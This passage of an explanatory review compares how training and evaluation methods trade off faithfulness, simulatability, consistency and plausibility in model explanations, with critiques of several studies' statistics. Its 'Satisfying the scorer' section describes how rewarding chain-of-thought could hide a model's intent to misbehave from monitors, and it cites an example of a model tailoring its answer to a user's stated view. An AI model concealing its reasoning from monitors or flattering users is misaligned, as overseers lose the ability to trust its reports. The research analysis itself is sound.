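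Training usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. In a separate test, Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions and then gave it harder ones from another source. Accuracy on the harder questions was almost unchanged (90.2% before training and 90.1% after), while the G-mean on the science questions rose from 61% to 84%. The training included no reward for correct answers, and Hase and Potts suspect that adding one would remove the small drops in accuracy seen elsewhere.

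### When simulatability is the definition of faithfulness

Counterfactual Simulation Training labels reasoning as faithful when the simulator predicts correctly. Because it uses one score for both simulatability and faithfulness, its results can show that training improved that score, but not that the two criteria are compatible. A text that ended with a list of the model's answers to fifty related questions would score extremely well on a test made of those questions, even if it gave no reasons.

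Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adopt the same definition openly. They trained nothing, but measured how well the explanations of 18 models helped other models predict their behaviour. The questions came from real records, such as descriptions of heart patients, and each counterfactual differed from the original in at most two features. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

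normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so it scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, with absolute gains of 4 to 11 points.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A substitute of this kind can't draw on the first model's internal workings, so it should do much worse if the score mostly measures self-knowledge. In fact it did only slightly worse:

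| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues stress that models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, and they reasonably take this difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the substitutes kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it seems to reflect reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. Simulatability alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular model that wrote it.

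*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a larger difference between models. It compared several kinds of explanation for three small open models answering questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini saw one question with the model's answer and predicted the answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched exactly.

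| Explanation | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Hong and Roth gave the observer Llama's chain of thought and asked it to predict the other models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama's own answers. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

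Hong and Roth also repeated the comparison with a student model that learned from the explanations, much like the student-teacher tests for attributions. Results from the two tests correlated most strongly for chains of thought, and weakly or negatively for attributions. Each correlation rests on only three models and two scoring rules, but simulatability can evidently depend on whether the observer reads the explanation or trains on it. Hong and Roth did not train any model to explain itself better, and they warn that a simulatable explanation may still be unfaithful.

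### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

A separate line of research, which Hase and Potts cite but do not follow, examines whether the chain of thought helps cause the answer. The basic test is to change or cut the reasoning, let the model continue from the altered text and see whether the answer changes. This is similar to comprehensiveness, except that part of the reasoning is removed instead of part of the input.

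A written explanation can causally influence a model's answer without making the model simulatable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a professor's note leads a model to answer B when it would otherwise have answered A. The model might write a one-sided argument for B that never mentions the note, and then base its answer on that argument. Removing the argument changes the answer, so the text passes the causal test, but an observer who reads it would wrongly predict that the model would also answer B without the note. Alternatively, the model might settle on B as soon as it reads the note and then write "I am following the professor". The observer would then predict correctly, but deleting the sentence would not change the model's answer.

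The T5 models from 2020 offer some evidence that simulatability and faithfulness don't rise and fall together. One model wrote its explanation after choosing the label, so the explanation could not have affected the label. Its leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) on SNLI was 4.3 (± 4.1), compared with 0.6 (± 0.9) for a model that wrote an explanation and then took it as input when choosing the label. On commonsense questions, the second model scored higher, at 3.8 (± 1.8) compared with −1.3 (± 4.0) for the first.

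Counterfactual Simulation Training could in principle widen the gap, because its rewriting step replaces the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer but keeps the answer. In one example, a user asks whether eating a spouse's doughnut was wrong and suggests that it was not. Before training, the model's reasoning noted the user's view but argued for "no" on other grounds. After training, it argued for "yes", said that it would adjust its response to match the user's perspective, and answered "no". The second text makes it much easier to predict what the model would answer without the suggestion. It is unknown whether the statement about adjusting affects the answer, because the main experiments measure faithfulness only by simulation. An easy test would be to delete that statement and have the model answer again.

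### Testing an explanation on the model itself

Explanations can also be checked against the model's own later behaviour, without an observer. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked a model to classify a text and then, in a new session, to give an explanation that makes a testable claim. For instance, the model had to list the words without which nobody could determine a review's sentiment. In a third session, it classified the review with those words blanked out. If it could still identify the sentiment, the explanation was unfaithful. The sessions have to be separate because a model with the earlier request in its context might change its answer to comply.

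The results depended on the model as well as the task. In sentiment classification, Llama 2 did best when it edited the text to reverse the predicted sentiment, Mistral did best when it listed the important words, and Falcon 40B did best when it blanked out those words itself.

Under this measure, faithfulness can conflict with simulatability. Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass the test by blanking out an entire paragraph, though they did not see this happen. Such an explanation would be faithful by this measure but useless to an observer.

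*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* applies the same idea to free-form sentences. If a model accepts the statement "The dog is barking at the girl" and explains that the dog is an animal, it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". The paper argues for using the model itself because an outside observer's score would depend on which observer was chosen. Hase and Potts ran into this problem when they trained with reinforcement learning alone, without rewriting. Most simulators gave very weak results, but one that reasoned before predicting did better.

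### Training for these checks

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka trained models directly for this kind of faithfulness. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-following model built on Llama 2. To build each training example, they blanked out every word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then taught the model to give that word as its explanation, to blank it out, or to replace it so that the answer changed.

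Faithfulness is the share of explanations that change the model's answer when applied to the input. It improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. The table gives faithfulness and accuracy for naming the word, both in per cent.

| Model | Task | Faithful explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Sentiment of tweets | 12.0 → 30.0 | 73.7 → 80.4 |
| | SNLI | 19.9 → 45.7 | 76.0 → 68.5 |
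| | News topics | 24.8 → 19.9 | 75.0 → 53.2 |
| 13B | Sentiment of tweets | 14.0 → 25.5 | 71.2 → 78.8 |
| | SNLI | 17.7 → 29.9 | 81.4 → 65.3 |
| | News topics | 18.5 → 28.1 | 81.5 → 59.7 |

The faithfulness scores look low partly because there is often no single word whose removal would change the answer. With only two labels, if removing some word flips the answer, removing the most influential word does too. The constructed explanations for tweets therefore reach roughly the highest possible score, 34% for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. After training, both models scored more than four-fifths of their limits.

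More worryingly, both models lost about 22 points of accuracy on news topics after training, and the larger one lost 16 on SNLI, although Doi and colleagues say that training caused no significant drop. Blanking out the word lowered accuracy less, by at most 1 point on news topics and 11 on SNLI. The training loss covered only the explanations, so these changes in the answers were a side effect.

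Doi and colleagues didn't measure simulatability, but Hong and Roth's experiment gives some reason to expect simulatability to conflict with this kind of faithfulness, since single words were the only kind of explanation that didn't help an observer. However, Hong and Roth studied questions about a passage, where a single word gives an observer little information. A single word such as "hate" may be enough when the text is a tweet.

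### Where consistency comes in

In an example from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose between four men dying if a car continued and four women dying if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. This second answer contradicted the stated principle, which misled every observer that used it to predict the answer. Explanations that misled all five observer models made up about 6% to 15% of the total, depending on the model being explained.

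Consistency and simulatability should therefore often improve together. Simulatability also has a hard limit, because no explanation can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models and found that even an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

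In 2024, Chen, Singh and colleagues trained for consistency with a method called explanation-consistency finetuning. As Hase and Potts describe it, the method creates artificial reasoning that agrees with the model's reasoning on an original input, then trains the model on it. Consistent explanations can still be unfaithful, since a model could cite the same principle every time without ever following it. Training could also remove the contradiction in the car example either by making the model stop swerving or by making its explanation include the sex of the victims as a reason. Both would make the explanations more consistent, but only the first would change the model's behaviour.

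None of these studies trains a language model for simulatability, consistency and a separately measured form of faithfulness and then reports how each affects the others. The closest result is that Counterfactual Simulation Training sometimes made answers easier to predict without help from the reasoning. Existing methods would allow an experiment like the one on IvRA, with simulation, self-checks and agreement across related questions as the three objectives.

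### Satisfying the scorer

Rewarding explanations may teach a model to write whatever earns a high score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' reasoning for signs of danger, says that a chain of thought may reveal things that training discourages in the final output, such as an intent to misbehave. It adds that if training also rewards the reasoning for looking good, these signs may disappear while the intent remains.

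The training methods described above also have weaknesses. If the weight R is too large, Counterfactual Simulation Training can raise the score by making the model follow cues more often, which gives it more cue-following to report. In earlier work, Hase and colleagues trained the observer alongside the model, and they acknowledge that the pair's language may drift away from ordinary human usage. Hase and Potts use a simulator that doesn't learn during training, which makes it less likely that the model and simulator will develop a private code.

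Held-out tests are the main reply to the objection. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with cues and tested it on other subjects:

| Questions | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| School science | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Everyday ethics | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Medical exams | 0.25 | 0.72 |

In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b trained with rewriting reached a G-mean of 81% on six kinds of cue absent from its training, so it had learned more than to mention particular cues. Reinforcement learning without rewriting reached about 67% and lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

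The model has not learned to be faithful in general, since training on cues did not carry over to general counterfactuals. The held-out tests change only the questions and cues, not the scoring rule, so they can't rule out that the model learned to satisfy that rule. A causal test or a self-check would be more convincing.

Doi and colleagues address the same objection by pointing out that their trained model names words like "hate" and "can't" in tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" in news, which they take as evidence that it isn't following a fixed pattern. This is weak evidence, because the explanations have to use words from the text, and news stories contain different words from tweets. Their stronger result is that training a model to name important words also made it better at changing a tweet to reverse its own prediction, which is a different task with a different test.

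Developers can also reward reasoning by mistake. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that automated graders had scored the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood calls this bad news but mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that the grading did not damage monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports more generally that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. This is very close to simulatability, so the evidence also does not establish whether the reasoning causes the answer.

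The behaviour a reward favours matters as much as whether the reasoning is rewarded at all. Counterfactual Simulation Training rewards the model for writing that it followed a cue. A grader that looked for sound reasoning would probably penalise that admission, so using both would give the model conflicting rewards.

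## Choosing the balance for a given use

How a designer should balance the criteria depends on what people will do with the explanations. Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend which loans to grant. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, so a short list of the most influential factors works best. A compliance officer checking whether the model used gender or race needs every factor, however small its effect. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate an experiment on whether different tasks call for different explanations. The results suggest that they do, although much of the evidence comes from the participants who did best.

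### A study of three tasks

Nofshin and colleagues defined their models with simple formulas and compared four kinds of attribution:

- *Faithful* explanations reproduce the model's outputs around each input as closely as possible.
- *Sparse* explanations give non-zero scores to only two features.
- *Robust* explanations are the same for every input.
- *Sparse and robust* explanations meet both of these conditions.

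They tried to make the last three kinds as faithful as the conditions allowed.

Testing every combination of task, model and explanation would have taken too many people, so they began with simulated users, which were small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. Out of 18 simulated conditions, they picked four in which the kind of explanation made a difference and repeated them with people. They recruited 287 participants online, but only 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of ten for each explanation in each test. The participants treated imaginary aliens with traits such as "glow", so they couldn't rely on medical knowledge. Each participant studied ten solved examples and then answered 30 questions.

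| Task | Expected to do best | Result for all participants | Result for the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Same |
| Tell whether a change raises or lowers a risk score | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse | Robust beat the other three |
| Predict a diagnosis | Faithful and sparse | Faithful clearly beat only sparse and robust | Faithful beat both robust kinds |
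| Predict a diagnosis under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences | Sparse beat faithful |

The simulated users had indicated 17 differences between explanations. Seven held for all participants, 13 held for the better half, and none was reversed.

The figures for the better half of each group need caution because Nofshin and colleagues selected those participants by the same scores they then compared. This leaves about five people per group, and the statistical test treats them as independent when they are the top of one small sample. Chance differences between groups therefore look more significant than they are. The finding that robust explanations beat faithful ones on what-if questions depends entirely on this comparison.

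The auditing result is the firmest. The forbidden trait often had a weight of only 0.05, while a sparse explanation listed just the two largest of about ten scores. The trait therefore showed up as zero even when the doctor had used it, and even a skilled participant could not have noticed. This reasoning should carry over to real audits. But real audits may be harder than the task was with faithful explanations, because participants only had to check whether one score was exactly zero. Trained networks rarely ignore a feature so completely, so a real auditor would also have to decide how much influence is too much.

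The diagnosis tests provide little evidence about faithfulness because their model relied on very few features, so a sparse explanation was already faithful. To make the "faithful" explanations longer, Nofshin and colleagues added scores of 0.6 or −0.6 to features that should have had none. The sparse explanations ended up slightly more faithful, with errors on 4% of inputs compared with 7% for the "faithful" ones. The result under time pressure shows that people in a hurry do worse with longer explanations, but the people tested didn't have to give up any faithfulness to get shorter ones.

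### Why robust explanations helped with what-if questions

In the what-if task, the model was a straight-line trend with ripples on top, much like the rippled line in earlier sections. The part that depends on the first feature, x, is:

20x + 5 sin(20x)

Its gradient is 20 + 100 cos(20x), which is negative at about 44% of points. At those points, a faithful local explanation indicates that raising x lowers the output, which is true for a tiny rise. But the ripples can lower the output by at most 10, while the overall trend adds 20 per unit of x, so any rise of more than 0.5 increases the output. The robust explanation gives x a score of 20 everywhere and is correct for every such rise.

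Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness on this model only within a distance of 0.05 from each input. Within that distance, the robust explanations had an average squared error of 23.7, about seven times the 3.3 of the faithful ones. For larger changes, the robust explanations could easily be the more faithful of the two. The experiment therefore shows that faithfulness over a short distance is the wrong target if people will ask about large changes, not that what-if reasoning benefits from unfaithful explanations.

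Some of the advantage may come from people ignoring the explanations. Several participants with robust explanations did this and worked out good rules from the ten examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which frees people to look at the inputs. The study had no group without explanations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How far the results generalise

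Nofshin and colleagues chose models in which they knew the criteria would conflict. They also chose 10 of the 30 questions in each test because simulated users had answered them correctly with the explanation expected to do best and incorrectly with others. The study is good evidence that the best explanation *can* depend on the task, but it can't show how often this happens with real models or how large the differences would be on ordinary questions.

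In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested attribution methods with 1,150 people in three real-world scenarios, including one about detecting bias. How much the methods helped varied widely between scenarios, so it is risky to choose a method for one use because it did well in another. But the study compared whole methods, which differ in many ways at once, so it gives less guidance on whether a bias detector needs more faithfulness or more consistency.

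Other comparisons of methods have the same limitation. Nofshin and colleagues cite two earlier studies of what-if questions, one favouring LIME and the other a method based on typical examples. Without knowing which properties made each method work, a designer cannot reliably predict the results in a third setting.

### Should faithfulness be a requirement?

Nofshin and colleagues used only explanations that were as faithful as their other limits allowed, because an explanation could otherwise be perfectly sparse but useless, giving every feature a score of zero.

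There is a good case for going further and requiring a minimum level of faithfulness. Readers usually can't tell when an explanation is unfaithful, whereas they can easily see when one is too long. Users' preferences are not a reliable safeguard either, since some participants in the ExpO study preferred a model whose explanations were less accurate. The harm is greatest in auditing, where an explanation that omits a model's use of race could lead an officer to approve an illegal system.

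One objection to requiring faithfulness is that researchers disagree about how to measure it. A strict limit on error within 0.05 of each input would have ruled out the explanations that seemed to work best for what-if questions. A designer also has to say whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency matters more, since the two measures can give conflicting results.

Another objection is that any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Subhash and colleagues distinguish between listing factors that don't affect the output and omitting factors that do. A patient who wants to lower a cardiac risk, or an applicant who wants a loan, needs a list with no false positives, because acting on a listed factor should change the output. They may not mind an incomplete list. Someone vetting the whole model needs a more complete explanation and can spend longer reading it. Requiring completeness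 in both cases would make the applicant's explanation worse.

These objections count more against a single universal standard than against having any standard. A sensible standard would require an explanation to be accurate about the question its reader will ask, over changes of the size the reader has in mind. The designer can then trade away accuracy about everything else.

### Four ways to choose

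A weighted sum is the easiest to train, and the designer can add terms freely. For example, Subhash and colleagues describe a loss that adds weighted penalties for complexity and unfairness to LIME's measure of fit. But a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for an unacceptable score on another. An auditor has no use for highlights that people find very convincing if the model barely depends on them. There may also be no set of weights that selects the most balanced option, as the film-review example showed.

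Setting a minimum level for one criterion and optimising another avoids both problems. The limits are also easier to discuss because they are in the criterion's own units. For example, Subhash and colleagues describe a rule that accepts an explanation as robust if its local stability is below a threshold. Local stability is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the size of the change in the input, within a small region. The threshold is hard to choose, because no model will pass if it is too strict and it has no effect if it is too lax. Since neural networks are trained by minimising a loss, the limit usually becomes a penalty during training, and the designer has to check afterwards that the model meets it on new data.

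A designer who can't set a threshold in advance can produce many options and let a person choose from the Pareto front. That person can then see how much each improvement would worsen the other criteria. For instance, the last small gain in consistency might double the error in faithfulness. For a fixed model, property-optimised explanations can trace such a front without retraining. When the model itself changes, every point requires a full training run, and random variation puts some models on the front by luck. Repeating the most promising settings with new random seeds is therefore worthwhile before choosing between them.

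The bank can also give the applicant and the compliance officer separate explanations of the same model, so that neither has to accept a compromise made for the other. This works for explanations computed after training, but a training loss that changes the model affects both audiences. Separate explanations may also seem to contradict each other, since an applicant's list of two factors could omit a small effect of gender that the officer sees. The bank should therefore label the short list as partial and let the officer compare it with the full version. Otherwise it could show each audience whichever explanation looked best.

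These approaches can be combined. Setting minimum levels first is best when an explanation could fail badly enough to be useless or harmful, and weights can then be used to reach those levels. Separate explanations make more sense when two groups of users have such different needs that no single explanation would meet both groups' minimum levels.

### UNIREX: faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy in one loss

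UNIREX, whose faithfulness losses IvRA later adapted, shows what a weighted sum can achieve and what it can hide. Chan and colleagues add up four losses:

total loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × plausibility loss

The plausibility loss trains the extractor, the part of the system that selects the rationale, to predict which words human annotators marked. In the *dual* version, the extractor and the classifier are separate language models, and the faithfulness losses adjust only the classifier. In the *shared* version, both use the same encoder, the part that turns text into internal representations, and the faithfulness losses also reach the extractor through it.

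Chan and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 on each faithfulness loss usually worked best. They report no results for other weights, and they selected models by validation accuracy, so these weights don't reflect any particular user's priorities.

Some of the criteria were compatible. On SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the shared version had a sufficiency score of 0.152 (lower is better) when trained for sufficiency without comprehensiveness. The combined model, which added the comprehensiveness loss, improved this to 0.113. IvRA's combined models showed no such gain.

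Faithfulness and plausibility also improved together on SST. Adding both faithfulness losses to a dual model trained for plausibility raised comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 and improved sufficiency from 0.255 to 0.167. Agreement with annotators rose from 84.4 to 85.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, and accuracy fell by about a point.

Changing the extractor's size had a smaller effect. Chan and colleagues conclude that larger output layers make rationales more plausible and less faithful. Going from the smallest layer to the largest raised agreement with annotators from 82.6 to 84.5 and worsened sufficiency from 0.113 to 0.154. But comprehensiveness was best with the middle size, so only one of the two faithfulness measures supports the conclusion.

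The results look quite different on MultiRC, the dataset of questions about passages. The last column shows a composite score Chan and colleagues use to compare methods.

| Version of UNIREX | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with annotators | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness losses, words selected by Integrated Gradients | 0.505 | −0.071 | 18.8 | 0.711 |
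| Plausibility loss only, dual | 0.127 | 0.322 | 71.8 | 0.708 |
| All losses, dual | 0.135 | 0.165 | 71.9 | 0.751 |
| All losses, shared | 0.198 | 0.171 | 71.7 | 0.784 |

The first two versions have almost the same composite score, although the first is by far the most faithful in the table and the second is the least. A compliance officer should choose the first, while someone who wants highlights that resemble a human's might choose the second. The shared version has a higher composite score than both, even though its comprehensiveness is less than half that of the first. The versions differ in architecture as well as in losses, so these results don't prove that plausibility training caused the drop in faithfulness. But a designer who looked only at the composite score would miss the drop.

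### Normalized Relative Gain

The composite is built from Normalized Relative Gain (NRG), which rescales each score by the range of scores among the methods being compared:

NRG = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If lower scores are better, the numerator is the highest score minus the method's own. The best method on each measure therefore gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Chan and colleagues average the measures within each criterion, such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency for faithfulness. They then average faithfulness, plausibility and task performance with equal weight.

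NRG is based on Average Relative Gain, but uses the best and worst scores in the group instead of a single reference model. Adding a model to the group can therefore change the NRG of the others.

Suppose model A scores 0.30 on one criterion and 0.60 on another, while model B scores 0.20 and 0.80, where higher is better on both. Each model is best on one criterion and worst on the other, so they tie at 0.5. The next two rows show the effect of adding a third model that is worse than both on every criterion.

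| Models compared | NRG of A | NRG of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C (0 and 0.55) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| A, B and D (0.19 and 0) | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Adding C makes B the winner and adding D makes A the winner, even though nobody would choose C or D. C's score of zero stretches the scale of the first criterion, which makes A's lead there look small. D does the same to the second criterion, where B leads.

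This affects the published results too. On MultiRC, the dual version with all losses has an F1 of 67.5, against 69.9 for the best method, and its task performance score is 0.93. That score is high because three of the other methods have an F1 below 42. Without those three, it would be 0.56.

Chan and colleagues report that their best version beats the strongest baselines by 32.9% on average. Their tables give the same figure if one compares the shared version's average composite score over five datasets (0.820) with that of the best overall baseline (0.617). The lead averages about 20% against the best baseline on each dataset. The version trained for plausibility with no faithfulness loss averages 0.748, 21% above the best overall baseline, so much of the reported gain doesn't depend on the faithfulness losses. The percentages are also hard to interpret because zero on this scale means "worst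 method in this comparison".

A composite score with fixed end points, such as the scores of an ordinary model and a specialist, would not change when someone added another model to the comparison. Someone would still have to choose the weights, even if they chose equal ones.

### When the gradients conflict

Whichever approach a designer picks, the gradients of the different losses can conflict during training. Each loss's gradient with respect to the model's parameters shows how to change them to reduce that loss. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step to reduce one loss increases the other. Training on a fixed weighted sum of the losses can then keep improving one criterion while making the other worse.

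*Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, January 2026) presents a method that avoids such steps when there are two losses. If the gradients agree, the method takes a weighted average of them. If they conflict, it first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then averages what is left.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of the two losses are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). These gradients conflict because their dot product is −2, which is negative. The table compares their plain average with the adjusted one. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the vector shown, and the changes are for a very small step.

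| Method | Vector | Change in first loss | Change in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 × step | −1.5 × step |
| Adjusted average | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.1 × step | −0.5 × step |

The adjusted vector is the average of two projections. Removing the part of (−2, 1) that lies along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). Removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along (−2, 1) leaves (0.2, 0.4). Their average is (0.1, 0.7), which reduces both losses, though the second falls more slowly than before.

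An ordinary weighted average of the two gradients could also have reduced both losses, but only with a weight between 0.67 and 0.71 on the first. This range shifts as the model learns, so a weight fixed at the start will often fall outside it.

The published formula reverses the designer's priorities when the gradients conflict. A higher λ, which the designer sets between 0 and 1, puts more weight on the first loss when the gradients agree, but more on the adjusted gradient that reduces only the second loss when they conflict. A designer who set λ to 0.9 to favour accuracy would therefore favour interpretability whenever the two conflicted. Swapping the two terms would fix this. Fouladi and Rahmani's main reported results use λ = 0.5, where the swap makes no difference.

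Under standard assumptions, the training method provably approaches a point where no small step can reduce both losses. That point may lie on the Pareto front, but the method doesn't determine whether it is the one a given user needs. The method also can't remove a trade-off that is built into the model and the task.

Their experiment provides little evidence that the method helps in practice. They trained a linear model with ten features on artificial data, with a second loss that rewarded it for ranking the features in a similar order to a larger network. Prediction error fell from 1,004 to 292 compared with ordinary training, but the interpretability loss hardly changed (0.0004 with ordinary training, 0.0005 with the new method). An ordinary linear model trained to completion already has the lowest possible squared error on its training data. With 1,000 training examples, an extra loss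 should have little room to improve on it, so the large drop in error probably means the ordinary model had not finished training. The experiment also didn't test faithfulness, simulatability or consistency.

Even so, recording the dot product takes little compute and would be informative in experiments like IvRA's. If the gradients of two losses rarely conflict, poor results from combining the losses are more likely to come from badly chosen loss weights or learning rates. Frequent conflict would suggest that the losses do compete, at least along the path that training took.

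### A procedure for designers

1. **Name the use.** The designer should write down who will read the explanation, what they will decide with it and how much time they have. For what-if questions, this includes the size of the changes they will ask about. "A compliance officer checks whether gender affected a loan decision" is specific enough to test, while "users understand the model" is not.

2. **Set minimum levels before training.** For the compliance officer, one limit might be that the explanation reveals the use of a forbidden feature in at least 95% of the cases where removing that feature changes the decision. Another might cap the loss of accuracy at one percentage point. Setting these limits in advance makes it harder to lower them quietly when a favourite model fails. If no model passes, the designer can try another architecture or give different users different explanations.

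3. **Tune each loss separately, then tune the combination.** The separate models show what is achievable on each criterion. The combination needs its own search over weights and learning rates, because IvRA's results suggest that a single learning rate can make compatible losses look incompatible. Simulated users can help to narrow down the options at this stage. All choices should use validation data, with the test data kept for the final comparison.

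4. **Report every criterion for every model.** With three losses, this means at least five models: an ordinary one, three specialists and the combination. The report should give raw scores and accuracy, with the variation between random seeds, and should normalise comprehensiveness and sufficiency for each model's attainable range. A composite score can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them.

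5. **Test the finalists with users on the actual task.** The test needs a group that sees no explanations, because explanations can make people worse at predicting a model. When Chan and colleagues asked five annotators to guess a model's verdict on 50 sentences from film reviews, they were right 92% of the time without highlights and at most 84% of the time with them. The comparison isn't exact, since the correct answer without highlights was the dataset's label and not a model's prediction, but it shows how well people can do from the text alone.

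The test should also include cases where the model behaves unexpectedly. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that people find it easier to predict a model whose answers match their own expectations, which can make the wrong explanation method look best. Automatic scores won't reveal this problem. In Chan and colleagues' study, two systems agreed almost equally well with human annotators (85.6 and 85.8), but people correctly predicted the first system's answers only 41% of the time, compared with 84% for the second. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to the first system's wrong answers. But that system was right on 81% of the full test set, and errors at that rate can't explain why people did worse than guessing.
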